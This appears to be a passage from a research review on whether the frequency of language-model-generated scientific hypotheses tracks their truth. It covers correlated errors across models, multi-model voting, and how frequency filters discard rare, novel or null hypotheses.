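| Set of 24 runs | Different hypotheses | True ones among them | Average appearances of a true one | Average appearances of a false one |
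|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 62 | 41 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Direct generation, later batch | 76 | 49 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Selected as believed but doubted by others | 93 | 68 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Selected as most likely to be true | 41 | 33 | 6.0 | 5.3 |

In direct generation, true hypotheses recurred 1.5 to 2 times as often as false ones. This is some of the best available evidence that frequency can track truth outside an exam. However, whether a hypothesis was proposed at all was more informative than how often it recurred. A random hypothesis from the full list had an 11 percent chance of being true, compared with 66 percent for one that appeared at least once in the first 24 direct runs. Weighting the hypotheses that appeared by how often they did so raises this only to 79 percent.

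When the model selected the hypotheses it considered safest, its answers became more uniform, and the false hypotheses that remained recurred nearly as often as the true ones. Only eight false hypotheses remained, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking for the most likely hypotheses could make recurrence rates both higher and less informative.

A hypothesis can recur often and receive a high panel rating yet still be false. One example was the claim that putting a 3×3 convolution (a common image-processing operation) on one connection helps less when a certain other connection is missing. It came up often in the direct runs, and its adjusted panel rating was a 97 percent chance of being true. The actual differences were 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 points, so it missed the 2-point threshold on one dataset by 0.07. The predicted direction was correct, and the hypothesis would have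 counted as true with a threshold of 1.5 points. In most sciences, a near miss like this would be a useful lead.

These results may not carry over to open science. The models may have memorized part of the data, since both tables are public and the strongest models' ratings predicted the truth very well. As with popularity, true hypotheses may also recur more often partly because the model tends to generate a familiar type that is more often true. About two-thirds of the directly generated hypotheses were of one simple type, in which the condition concerns the same connection as the change. Hypotheses of this type are true 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for the rest.

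### Is sampling a way to read a model's beliefs?

Some researchers simply assume that frequency reflects plausibility. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system in which one language model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, such as what makes an argument persuasive, and another tests them statistically. The researchers assume that a model has an implicit distribution q(H) over hypotheses that reflects how plausible each one is, and that asking for a hypothesis draws a sample from it.

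A model defines a distribution over its answers, but the claim that this distribution reflects plausibility needs evidence. As evidence, Sengupta and colleagues cite earlier work and a table of their own results on how accurately various methods classify texts and images. For example, GPT-4o detected deception with 65 percent accuracy when prompted directly and 78 percent when given ExperiGen's hypotheses. These figures suggest that the model has some information about the subject and that tested hypotheses help, but they don't measure whether hypotheses that appear more often are more plausible.

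A more realistic assumption might be that

q(H) ∝ a(H) × π(H),

where π(H) is the plausibility of H and a(H) is the attention that writers give it. Suppose one hypothesis has a plausibility of 30 percent and an attention weight of 1, and another has a plausibility of 10 percent and a weight of 6. The products are 0.3 and 0.6, so the model proposes the second hypothesis twice as often, although it is a third as plausible. Frequencies would then give the right order only among hypotheses that have received similar attention.

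Yang and Shi found another reason for doubt when they asked Sonnet to rate the hypotheses in separate calls, without telling it which ones it had proposed. Sonnet gave a probability of 55 percent or more to only 54 percent of the hypotheses it had generated directly. Within the drafted pools, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.51 for telling true hypotheses from false ones, which is about chance. The hypotheses a model proposes can therefore be quite different from those it rates as likely, and it isn't clear which should count as its beliefs.

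ExperiGen doesn't depend much on the assumption that frequency tracks plausibility. It prompts for hypotheses that differ from those it has already confirmed, and it accepts one only after a statistical test. Sengupta and colleagues also show why significance in existing data isn't enough. An older method found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts Republican speakers in the US Congress, with p below 0.001. But the majority party uses the phrase more, and 95 percent of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the effect reversed. Health records can contain the same kind of confounder.

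### Proposals tested at the bench

The breast cancer study by Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested 12 drug pairs from GPT-4 in a laboratory, but the team did not count how often GPT-4 proposed each pair or report using repeated runs to select them. The successful pairs are evidence that GPT-4 can propose pairs worth testing, but they neither support nor undermine a frequency filter. Hammad and Sanz counted how often their physics hypotheses recurred but did not test them, so their study also lacks a comparison between frequency and test results.

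The cancer study offers a small hint about what recurrence might track. Disulfiram appeared in four of the 12 pairs, more than any other drug. It was also the most potent drug on its own, stopping tumour cells at lower concentrations than doxorubicin, a standard cancer drug. But the pairs containing it did not do especially well, as two of the four had positive synergy scores, compared with three of the other eight. The drug the model proposed most often was therefore a good choice on its own, but its frequency was little guide to the hypotheses the team was testing, which concerned combinations.

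The team also compared GPT-4 with Gemini and PubMedGPT, a model specialised in medicine. The models often chose the same drugs, but the pairs varied more. Counting votes by drug would therefore show far more agreement than counting them by pair. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues suggest studying pair frequencies in future work.

After receiving the results of the first screen, GPT-4 proposed four new pairs, three of which had positive scores, compared with five of the original 12. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a round of real measurements can improve the next proposals.

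### The missing experiment

A decisive test would sample hypotheses at every level of frequency and compare how they do. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose a question with a cheap, uniform test.** A screen of drug pairs on one cell line would do. Every pair gets the same doses and the same number of repeats, so widely prescribed drugs have no advantage.
2. **Generate the hypotheses.** Collect several hundred runs with varied wording and a fixed number of hypotheses per run. Merge the equivalent ones before anyone sees a result.
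3. **Divide them into frequency bands.** For example, one band could hold hypotheses that appear in a single run, and others those that appear in up to 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent of runs. A final band should hold random pairs that the model never proposed, to show whether being proposed matters at all.
4. **Match the bands for literature coverage.** For each frequent hypothesis, choose rarer ones with a similar number of papers published before the model's training data ended. The most informative cases are frequent hypotheses that few people have written about, and rare ones that many have.
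5. **Ask experts to rate plausibility.** They should do this before the tests and without knowing the frequencies. The ratings would show whether frequency tracks plausibility, separately from whether it tracks truth.
6. **Test blind.** The laboratory should receive coded samples in random order, with the outcome measure and the analysis fixed in advance. A second laboratory should repeat the positive results.

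Human experts are a safer choice than a language model for the ratings. When Yang and Shi tuned a system to raise the novelty and quality ratings it got from a language model, those ratings rose in every comparison, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46 to 68 percent.

The main analysis could fit

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln(1 + L),

where p is the probability that a hypothesis passes the test, f is its recurrence rate and L is the number of earlier papers about it. The random pairs have no recurrence rate, so they need a separate comparison. If β₁ is clearly above zero, frequency adds something that a literature search would miss. If it is close to zero while β₂ is positive, frequency is mostly an indirect way of counting papers. Matching may also prove impossible because nearly every frequent hypothesis is a popular one. In that case, nobody could separate the two in that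 field, and a user of the filter would have no reason to prefer it to a count of papers.

The number of tests depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10 percent of the hypotheses in a low band pass and 25 percent in a high band. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level, each band needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.15² ≈ 97 hypotheses.

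Six bands would then take nearly 600 tests, which is realistic for an automated laboratory but far too many for a series of clinical trials. A cheaper first step would be to test the 49 drugs that Yan and colleagues set aside against the same health records. But at the same pass rates, a comparison of 10 frequent drugs with 49 rare ones would detect the difference only about 18 percent of the time, even if the records contained enough cases for every drug.

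## Do different models give independent votes?

Running a model repeatedly won't filter out an error it makes consistently. Adding other models to the vote might, since a model from another company may not make the same mistake.

Different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third expected by chance.

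### What could make models err differently?

Models can differ in their training data, their post-training (the later stage that tunes a model towards answers people prefer), the sources they search and their prompts.

Using models from different developers makes their votes somewhat more independent. In a second comparison of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge.

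Among the strongest models, using models from different developers may add very little independence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. The errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their developers and architectures differ.

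Varying the prompt is a weak substitute for varying the model. Hossain and colleagues found that judges given the same style of prompt shared no more error than judges given different styles. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving runs of one model different strategies for competition maths, such as working backwards, did not fix correlated errors. Ding's data showed that rewording a prompt can change a model's answer, but this does not necessarily make the vote more accurate.

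Giving each model a separate retrieval source could do more to make their votes independent, because each model would bring in evidence that the others lack. But two models that search the same literature will find the same published mistakes.

### Twelve models and 102 papers

The most direct test on scientific hypotheses comes from Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They used three models each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers: 50 from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model did two tasks:

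- **Recover a hypothesis.** The model read a summary of a paper's experiments, without the results, and inferred the hypothesis behind them.
- **Propose a new one.** The model read the full paper and wrote one novel, testable hypothesis that went beyond it.

Every model did each task ten times per paper, which gave 24,480 hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues then embedded each one and averaged the cosine similarity between hypotheses for the same paper.

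| Task and field | Same model | Same provider, different models | Different providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover, materials science | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Recover, biology | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Propose, materials science | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Propose, biology | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

New hypotheses varied more than recovered ones, as expected. But for the same paper, switching to another provider's model lowered the similarity between new hypotheses by only 0.07 or 0.08 compared with rerunning the same model. New hypotheses about different papers had much lower similarities, 0.39 in materials science and 0.30 in biology.

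They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. The calculation divides the matrix of pairwise similarities by the number of items, finds its eigenvalues λ, which sum to 1, and computes

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Ten identical hypotheses have one nonzero eigenvalue, equal to 1, and score 1. Ten hypotheses with no similarity have ten eigenvalues of 0.1 and score 10.

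In materials science, sets of ten new hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 on average, and sets with one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. In biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Sets of ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, so even unrelated ideas score well below 10.

The Vendi score adds little information beyond the average similarities. If every pair in a set of ten had a similarity of 0.72, the set would score 3.1, and at 0.64 it would score 3.8. The reported scores of 2.9 and 3.6 are close to these, so the rise mostly reflects the fall in average similarity.

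Bisht and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, because it rewards answers that human raters find familiar. Their experiment can't test this, since it doesn't compare any model before and after post-training. Hossain and colleagues made that comparison with three small open models. Fine-tuning slightly lowered the average error correlation, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because commercial post-training is far more extensive.

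### Are similar hypotheses the same hypothesis?

The embedding method comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, who gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes.

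To interpret such similarities, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a language model label the main idea of each response. Pairs of responses to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 even when their main ideas differed. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some convergence remained.

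In Bisht and colleagues' test, the similarity between providers was 0.64 to 0.69, which is below that median. The prompts were different, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a similarity of 0.64 could occur even if every model proposed a different hypothesis about the same paper. Semantic clustering of the 24,480 outputs would show more clearly whether the models proposed the same hypotheses.

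Models may also share an idea because it is right, or at least the sensible next step. The prompt asked for a hypothesis based on a gap identified in the paper, and a paper may identify only a few. Human experts might converge in the same way, but neither Jiang and colleagues nor Bisht and colleagues measured how similar human answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting what people write.

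### Votes with an answer key

Tests with known answers can show whether models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

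Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models averaged 0.746, and the vote beat 11 of them. Voting was a good choice unless someone already knew which models were best.

They also infer that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of questions. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of collective knowledge.

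Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling newer than the models' training data. Open scientific questions have the same problem, because the decisive evidence may not exist yet, in which case every model has to answer without it.

### When does a mixed panel help?

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports better results. Qwen3-235B generated 12 candidate answers to each problem in seven question sets. Liu compared a vote among those 12 answers with the choice of a four-model panel, whose members had each solved the problem separately. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, the single-model vote chose the right answer for 11 and the panel for 17. On 674 olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 65.4 percent with the vote to 72.6 percent with the panel. On GPQA it rose only from 33.3 to 35.9 percent, a gain that could be due to chance.

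Some of this gain might come from adding stronger models, so Liu compared mixed panels with panels of repeated runs that had the same average accuracy. The only clear benefit in this comparison was on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where mixing added 12.5 to 16.7 points. The difference on GPQA and the 2025 AIME was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

Liu measures a vote's accuracy by how often the winning answer is right, and its calibration by how well the level of agreement separates right winners from wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, the mixed panels were more accurate, but their agreement was a worse guide to which answers to trust, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. A hypothesis filter uses the recurrence rate as well as the winner, so a mixed panel might put a better hypothesis first and still give less informative rates further down the list.

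For a gain, the models' errors must differ and there must be room for improvement. The models should also be about equally strong, since Liu found that a vote does not beat the best member of a very unequal panel. The Colombian panel was very unequal, with scores from 0.577 to 0.905, so its result is consistent with Liu's.

The models must also have few misconceptions in common. Suppose that each wrong model picks the most popular wrong answer with probability s. The probability that all M models agree on that answer is then

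P(all M are wrong) × sᴹ.

Four wrong models agree on it 6 percent of the time when s is 0.5 and 66 percent of the time when s is 0.9. Liu's four models were unanimously wrong on none of 530 maths problems and on 6 of the 198 GPQA questions. Two of those six were grading mistakes. On one of the other four, all the models made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

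Forecasting is closer to hypothesis testing, because nobody knows the answer when the model is trained. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models' forecasts on 94 questions that were resolved after every model's training data ended. It reports that learned rules for combining the forecasts beat every individual model and all the standard pooling methods. However, a prediction market was more accurate than any of the models.

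### Several models, or copies of the best one?

More independence doesn't always lead to a better decision. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But three of the frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had an effective number of only 1.41 and reached 93.3 percent when voting without the others.

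In *MOOSE-Chem2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a committee of three copies of GPT-4o-mini with one made up of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-flash and Claude-3-haiku. Their program adds detail to a rough chemistry hypothesis step by step, and the committee decides whether each change is an improvement.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, chose the three copies' final hypotheses in 37.5 percent of comparisons and the mixed committee's in 29.2 percent. With Gemini-1.5-flash as the judge, the figures were 27.1 and 8.3 percent, and most comparisons were ties. The percentages fit about 48 comparisons, so the gap with GPT-4o-mini as the judge is only about four cases. The models are old, and a hypothesis being chosen by another model is not evidence that it is true, but the result is a modest reason not to assume that a mixed committee is better.

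Another design uses a second model only when the first model's answers differ across runs. Saluru (2026), in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, ran Gemini three times on 172 questions and sent Claude the 31 on which the runs disagreed. The score was 82.0 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for a vote among the three Gemini runs. Using Claude only for these questions saves money, but it can't correct an error that all three runs make, because the system accepts any answer they agree on.

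### Measuring error correlation on a pilot set

Anyone planning a multi-model vote can measure how much the models' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did this for nine models from seven families, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For a hypothesis filter, the method could work as follows:

1. **Collect questions with known answers from the same field.** Findings published after the models' training data ended are best, because the models can't have memorised them. Liu's estimates were usable with 198 questions and fairly precise with 500.
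2. **Run every model on every question.** Use the same prompts and output format as the real filter, and record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one.
3. **Compute the correlation for each pair of models.** If the models are wrong on shares a and b of the questions, and both are wrong on a share c, the correlation is (c − ab) / √[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]. For two models that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, and both wrong 18 percent of the time, it is 0.43.
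4. **Convert the average into an effective number of votes.** Kohli's average was 0.391, which makes nine models worth 2.18 votes. Recomputing this on random resamples of the questions gave a 95 percent interval of 2.07 to 2.31.
5. **Compare the vote with the best single model.** Kohli's panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8 percent. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have scored about 94 percent.
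6. **Count how often wrong models give the same wrong answer.** The correlation in step 3 ignores this, but it matters for open questions, where two models can both be wrong and still propose different hypotheses.

A few mistakes in the reference answers have little effect on the average correlation. When Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped up to 10 percent of the answers, it stayed between 0.208 and 0.226.

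In the pilot, all nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9 percent of them, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 compared with the panel's overall accuracy. If that ratio applied to a hypothesis with a 5 percent chance of being true, agreement among all nine models would raise the chance to about 17 percent.

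## What does a frequency filter throw away?

A threshold on the recurrence rate removes every hypothesis that a model rarely proposes, whether it is true or false. Most stochastic hallucinations are rare, which is why the filter can work. But sound ideas can be rare too, and new ones are especially likely to be, because the training text contains little that leads to them. An obvious next step, however, may come up often even if nobody has published it.

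The numbers in this example are invented. A model lists 15 hypotheses in each of 100 runs, which gives 200 different hypotheses after duplicates are merged. Of these, 22 are true, and 11 of those 22 are also new.

| Keep hypotheses that appear in | Hypotheses kept | True | Share that are true | True and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any run | 200 | 22 | 11% | 11 |
| At least 5% of runs | 60 | 12 | 20% | 4 |
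| At least 20% of runs | 25 | 8 | 32% | 2 |
| At least 50% of runs | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 |

The strictest threshold raises the share of true hypotheses from 11 to 40 percent, but it discards 18 of the 22 true ones and every new hypothesis.

Questions with known answers show how often a vote discards a correct answer. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. The right answer won the vote in 78.4 percent of cases but appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7 percent, so the vote discarded a right answer about 9 percent of the time. Keeping the five most common answers instead of only the winner would have avoided most of this loss, because those five included the right answer almost as often as all 16 responses did.

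A rare good answer can lose a vote even when better answers get more weight. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that when several bad answers are each more probable than the best one, a weighted vote can keep failing no matter how many runs it uses, even if the weights come from an accurate measure of quality.

### Which hypotheses do models rarely propose?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared hypotheses from 26 models with those of working scientists. A language model extracted the research question, some background and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The 26 models then proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone.

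Authors then received five of these hypotheses about their own paper, chosen to differ from one another. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how likely they were to pursue it. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

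The 19 models that answered without reasoning proposed hypotheses for the same paper that were more alike than those of any other group. Reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range of ideas. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong exam answers agree more, but the two findings are compatible. Althoubi's concerns repeated runs of one model, while Bao and colleagues compared different models on open questions. If reasoning also makes repeated runs of one model vary more on open questions, a fixed threshold will discard more of a reasoning model's ideas.

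The human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often. A null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship, such as "this drug does not slow Alzheimer's disease". Two agents that could search the web had the same weakness. A frequency filter would make the shortage worse, because it discards hypotheses that appear in few runs.

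The prompt may explain part of this gap, because it specified "publishable" hypotheses and journals prefer positive findings. However, the authors' own hypotheses came from papers they had already written, so a similar pressure probably applied to those too.

Scientists gave higher probability ratings and lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. When the cosine similarity to the scientist's own hypothesis was 0.2 higher, the probability rating was about 0.7 points higher and the novelty rating about 0.6 points lower. This could reflect bias in favour of familiar ideas. It could also reflect knowledge, since the scientists had just studied the question and often had evidence for their own hypothesis.

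Probability also mattered most when scientists said which ideas they would pursue. An extra point for probability raised their interest about two and a half times as much as an extra point for novelty or feasibility. A scientist who picks from a filtered list may therefore narrow it further towards safe ideas.

### Could this narrow a whole field?

Bao and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 38.9 million medicine and social science papers published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, but it rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a larger rise in medicine. The range of topics in medicine widened and then narrowed.

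The role of language models in these observed trends is inferred, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the end of the surge in pandemic research. Models may also have changed how scientists write abstracts more than which hypotheses they test.

The rest of the argument comes from a simulation, in which many studies estimate the same effects. Each study reports the true effect plus a bias shared by all the studies and an error of its own, which may be correlated with the errors of other studies. If n studies address one question, the mean squared error of their average is

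B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

where B is the shared bias, σ is the typical size of one study's error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. More studies reduce only the last term, for the same reason that extra runs stop adding effective votes.

In the simulation, moving from no AI to full automation raises n from 3 to 30, but it also raises ρ from 0.01 to 0.20 and adds a shared blind spot. The share of null results that go unpublished rises from 90 to 98 percent, which pushes the average of the published estimates too high. Net knowledge, which Bao and colleagues define as 1 minus the average squared error, was 0.47 under full automation and 0.76 when they switched off the suppression of null results.

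That comparison overstates the harm from AI, because most of the suppression was already there with human researchers. With the same settings, the formula gives about 0.50 for a field that uses no AI, barely above 0.47 for full automation. The simulation shows how losing null results can cancel the benefit of doing ten times as many studies, but the size of the effect depends on parameter values the researchers chose.

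### A task where rarer hypotheses explained more

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, found a case where rare hypotheses, which a frequency filter would discard, seemed to be better than common ones. The task was to explain why one paper in a pair received higher peer-review scores than the other, across 5,000 pairs of conference submissions, mostly in computer science.

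A model read 50 pairs of papers and proposed five hypotheses, such as that the weaker paper lacked theoretical rigour. A language model then checked each hypothesis against all 5,000 pairs. It counted a pair as explained if the higher-scoring paper was better on the quality the hypothesis named. The next round used 50 pairs that no hypothesis had explained, and asked for five hypotheses different from the earlier ones. After four rounds, the 20 hypotheses explained 97 percent of the pairs.

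The researchers also asked the model 250 times for a list of 20 hypotheses, without showing it any papers. The share of lists that contained a given hypothesis is very close to a recurrence rate. The averages below are calculated from their figures for each hypothesis.

| Round | Average recurrence without data | Average share of pairs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 13% |
| 2 | 35% | 39% |
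| 3 | 35% | 36% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

A filter with a 50 percent threshold would have kept six of the 20 hypotheses. Those six explained an average of 27 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent for the 14 it would have discarded. Lack of theoretical rigour appeared in 92 percent of the lists but explained 18 percent of pairs. Weak links to neighbouring fields appeared in 6 percent of the lists and explained 77 percent of pairs.

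The main weakness is that a language model decided what counted as explained. Human reviewers mentioned links to neighbouring fields in only 1 percent of their comments. Bao and colleagues see this as a sign of an unwritten rule, but the judge may have given the better paper credit for everything. Later rounds also had the advantage of including the unexplained pairs and an instruction to think of something different. The study therefore shows that a model's typical first answers can fit the data poorly, but not that rare hypotheses are generally better.

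### Searching without losing variety

The simplest way to get more varied hypotheses is to raise the sampling temperature. Lee, Koh and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, found that this helps only up to a point, because the text deteriorates.

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, instead build variety into the search. Their program, EvoDiverse, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, works as follows:

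1. It keeps two pools of candidates, one "cold" and one "hot". Here, temperature means how tolerant the selection is.
2. In both pools, a language model alters or combines existing candidates, and a program scores the results.
3. The cold pool keeps mostly the best scorers, while the hot pool also keeps many weaker ones.
4. From time to time, the program proposes swapping a hot candidate for a cold one. It always accepts if the hot one scores better. Otherwise it accepts with a probability that falls exponentially as the gap in scores grows.

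Promising ideas from the hot pool can then reach the cold pool for refinement, while unusual ones survive long enough to improve.

In a search for molecules that block the enzyme JNK3, limited to 10,000 evaluations, EvoDiverse ended with about 90 distinct candidates, compared with about 50 for a standard evolutionary search. Its ten best candidates had an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.66 for the standard search, although the margins of error overlap. For a second enzyme, both methods had a final score of 0.82.

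Variety alone was not enough to produce good solutions. In a problem about packing 26 circles into a square, EvoDiverse produced the best packing of the four methods, while two pools that never exchanged candidates produced the worst, even though they were almost as varied as EvoDiverse's.

The researchers did not compare EvoDiverse with a frequency filter. EvoDiverse needs a program that can score thousands of candidates, and even the molecule scores were only predictions of activity. The method therefore suits questions that a program can test with little computation, and most open hypotheses in medicine can't be tested that way.

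### Speculating first and criticising later

Criticism can replace a scoring program. Rodríguez Álvarez's system, in which one model speculates and another objects, ran for eight rounds on each problem. The 180 runs covered two problems, desalination (with two random seeds) and parliamentary deadlock. Some runs left out part of the system, such as the prompts that bring in ideas from other disciplines.

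| Method | Valid hypotheses | Feasible hypotheses | Originality | Rarity of the combination of disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 41% | 68% | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Model revises its own draft | 66% | 95% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Full system | 44% | 94% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Full system without prompts from other disciplines | 56% | 100% | 0.65 | 0.67 |

A hypothesis is valid here if it is specific, feasible, logically possible and not a duplicate. Removing the prompts from other disciplines made every hypothesis feasible but the combinations less unusual. Raising a recurrence threshold involves much the same trade-off.

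Self-revision produced more valid hypotheses than the full system, with far fewer model calls, and its hypotheses were nearly as original. The results therefore only partly support speculation followed by criticism. The originality score measures only differences in wording, and the language model's feasibility grades may not match expert opinion. In Bao and colleagues' survey, the ratings of the three model judges tested had correlations of at most 0.35 with scientists' ratings.

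Training a critic on expert ratings may work better. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on their survey data. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated more probable 67 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Such a model could help choose which rare hypotheses to reconsider, although it predicts expert opinion rather than whether a hypothesis is true.

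### When is a frequency filter still the right choice?

A hypothesis is worth testing if the probability that it is true, multiplied by the value of a true hypothesis, exceeds the cost of the test. In the invented example, 27 percent of the hypotheses that appear in 20 to 50 percent of runs are true, compared with 11 percent of those that appear in 5 to 20 percent of runs and 7 percent of those that appear in fewer. If a true hypothesis is worth five times the cost of a test, its chance of being true must be above 20 percent to justify testing, so the filter should keep only hypotheses that appear in at least 20 percent of runs. If a true hypothesis is worth 20 times the cost, the chance need only be above 5 percent, so even the rarest group is worth testing.

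A strict filter therefore makes sense when tests are expensive and a known good candidate is enough. For example, a hospital group with money for one clinical trial may care much more about whether a drug works than about whether the idea is new. It should still compare the filtered list with a literature search, since the drugs that GPT-4 named most often for Alzheimer's disease were already well known.

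A laboratory that can run hundreds of cheap tests, or one that is looking for something new, should set a low threshold or none. A laboratory between these extremes can test the frequent hypotheses and reserve part of its budget for a random sample of the rare ones. In the example, ten tests from the rarest group would find at least one true hypothesis about half the time. Over several projects, the laboratory could also use these samples to estimate how many true hypotheses the threshold discards.

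## Which checks catch the errors that voting leaves in?

Voting can leave in any false idea that a model repeats consistently, and semantic entropy misses these errors too. Finding them requires evidence from outside the model that proposed the hypothesis. This table lists four kinds of check, from least to most independent of that model.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
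| Another language model compares the hypotheses | Contradictions, vague claims, quirks of the first model | Misconceptions that the models share |
| A literature search for each supporting claim | Invented references, false premises | Mistakes in the literature |
| A test on existing data that the model has not seen | Patterns that hold only in the original data | Confounding that affects both datasets |
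| A new experiment with its prediction fixed in advance | False hypotheses that fit the earlier data | A faulty assay or a lucky result |

### Does the literature support the premises?

A literature search is a good first check because it takes little effort and can expose a false premise before anyone tests the hypothesis. If the search finds no support for an output that the model produces often, the repetition can even be a warning sign.

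Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026), in *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, apply this idea to query expansion, in which a language model adds related terms to a search query. Their method concerns search terms, not hypotheses, but the problem is similar, since a model may keep adding a term that has little to do with the question. They compute three numbers between 0 and 1 for each term:

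- **Frequency, f:** the share of samples that contain the term.
- **Reproducibility, ρ:** the share of altered prompts that still produce the term after a program randomly drops and recombines parts of the query.
- **Grounding, γ:** how strongly the best-matching document among the top search results supports the term.

The score is

s = γ − λρ(1 − γ) + μf,

where λ and μ set the size of the penalty and the bonus. A term that comes back even when much of the query is missing probably reflects the model's habits more than the question. This does no harm if documents support the term, so the penalty shrinks as grounding rises.

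Suppose someone searches for how itraconazole affects breast tumours, with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.2. All the numbers here are invented.

| Term | Grounding | Reproducibility | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.970 |
| Ergosterol | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.125 |
| An unrelated gene | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

A vote would rank ergosterol first because models associate it with itraconazole. But human cells don't make ergosterol, so documents about breast tumours rarely mention it, and it gets the lowest score.

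Recurrence still raises a term's score when the term is well grounded. If ρ and f are equal, more recurrence lowers the score only when γ is below 1 − μ/λ, which is 0.6 in this example. Jaiswal and colleagues do not report the weights they used.

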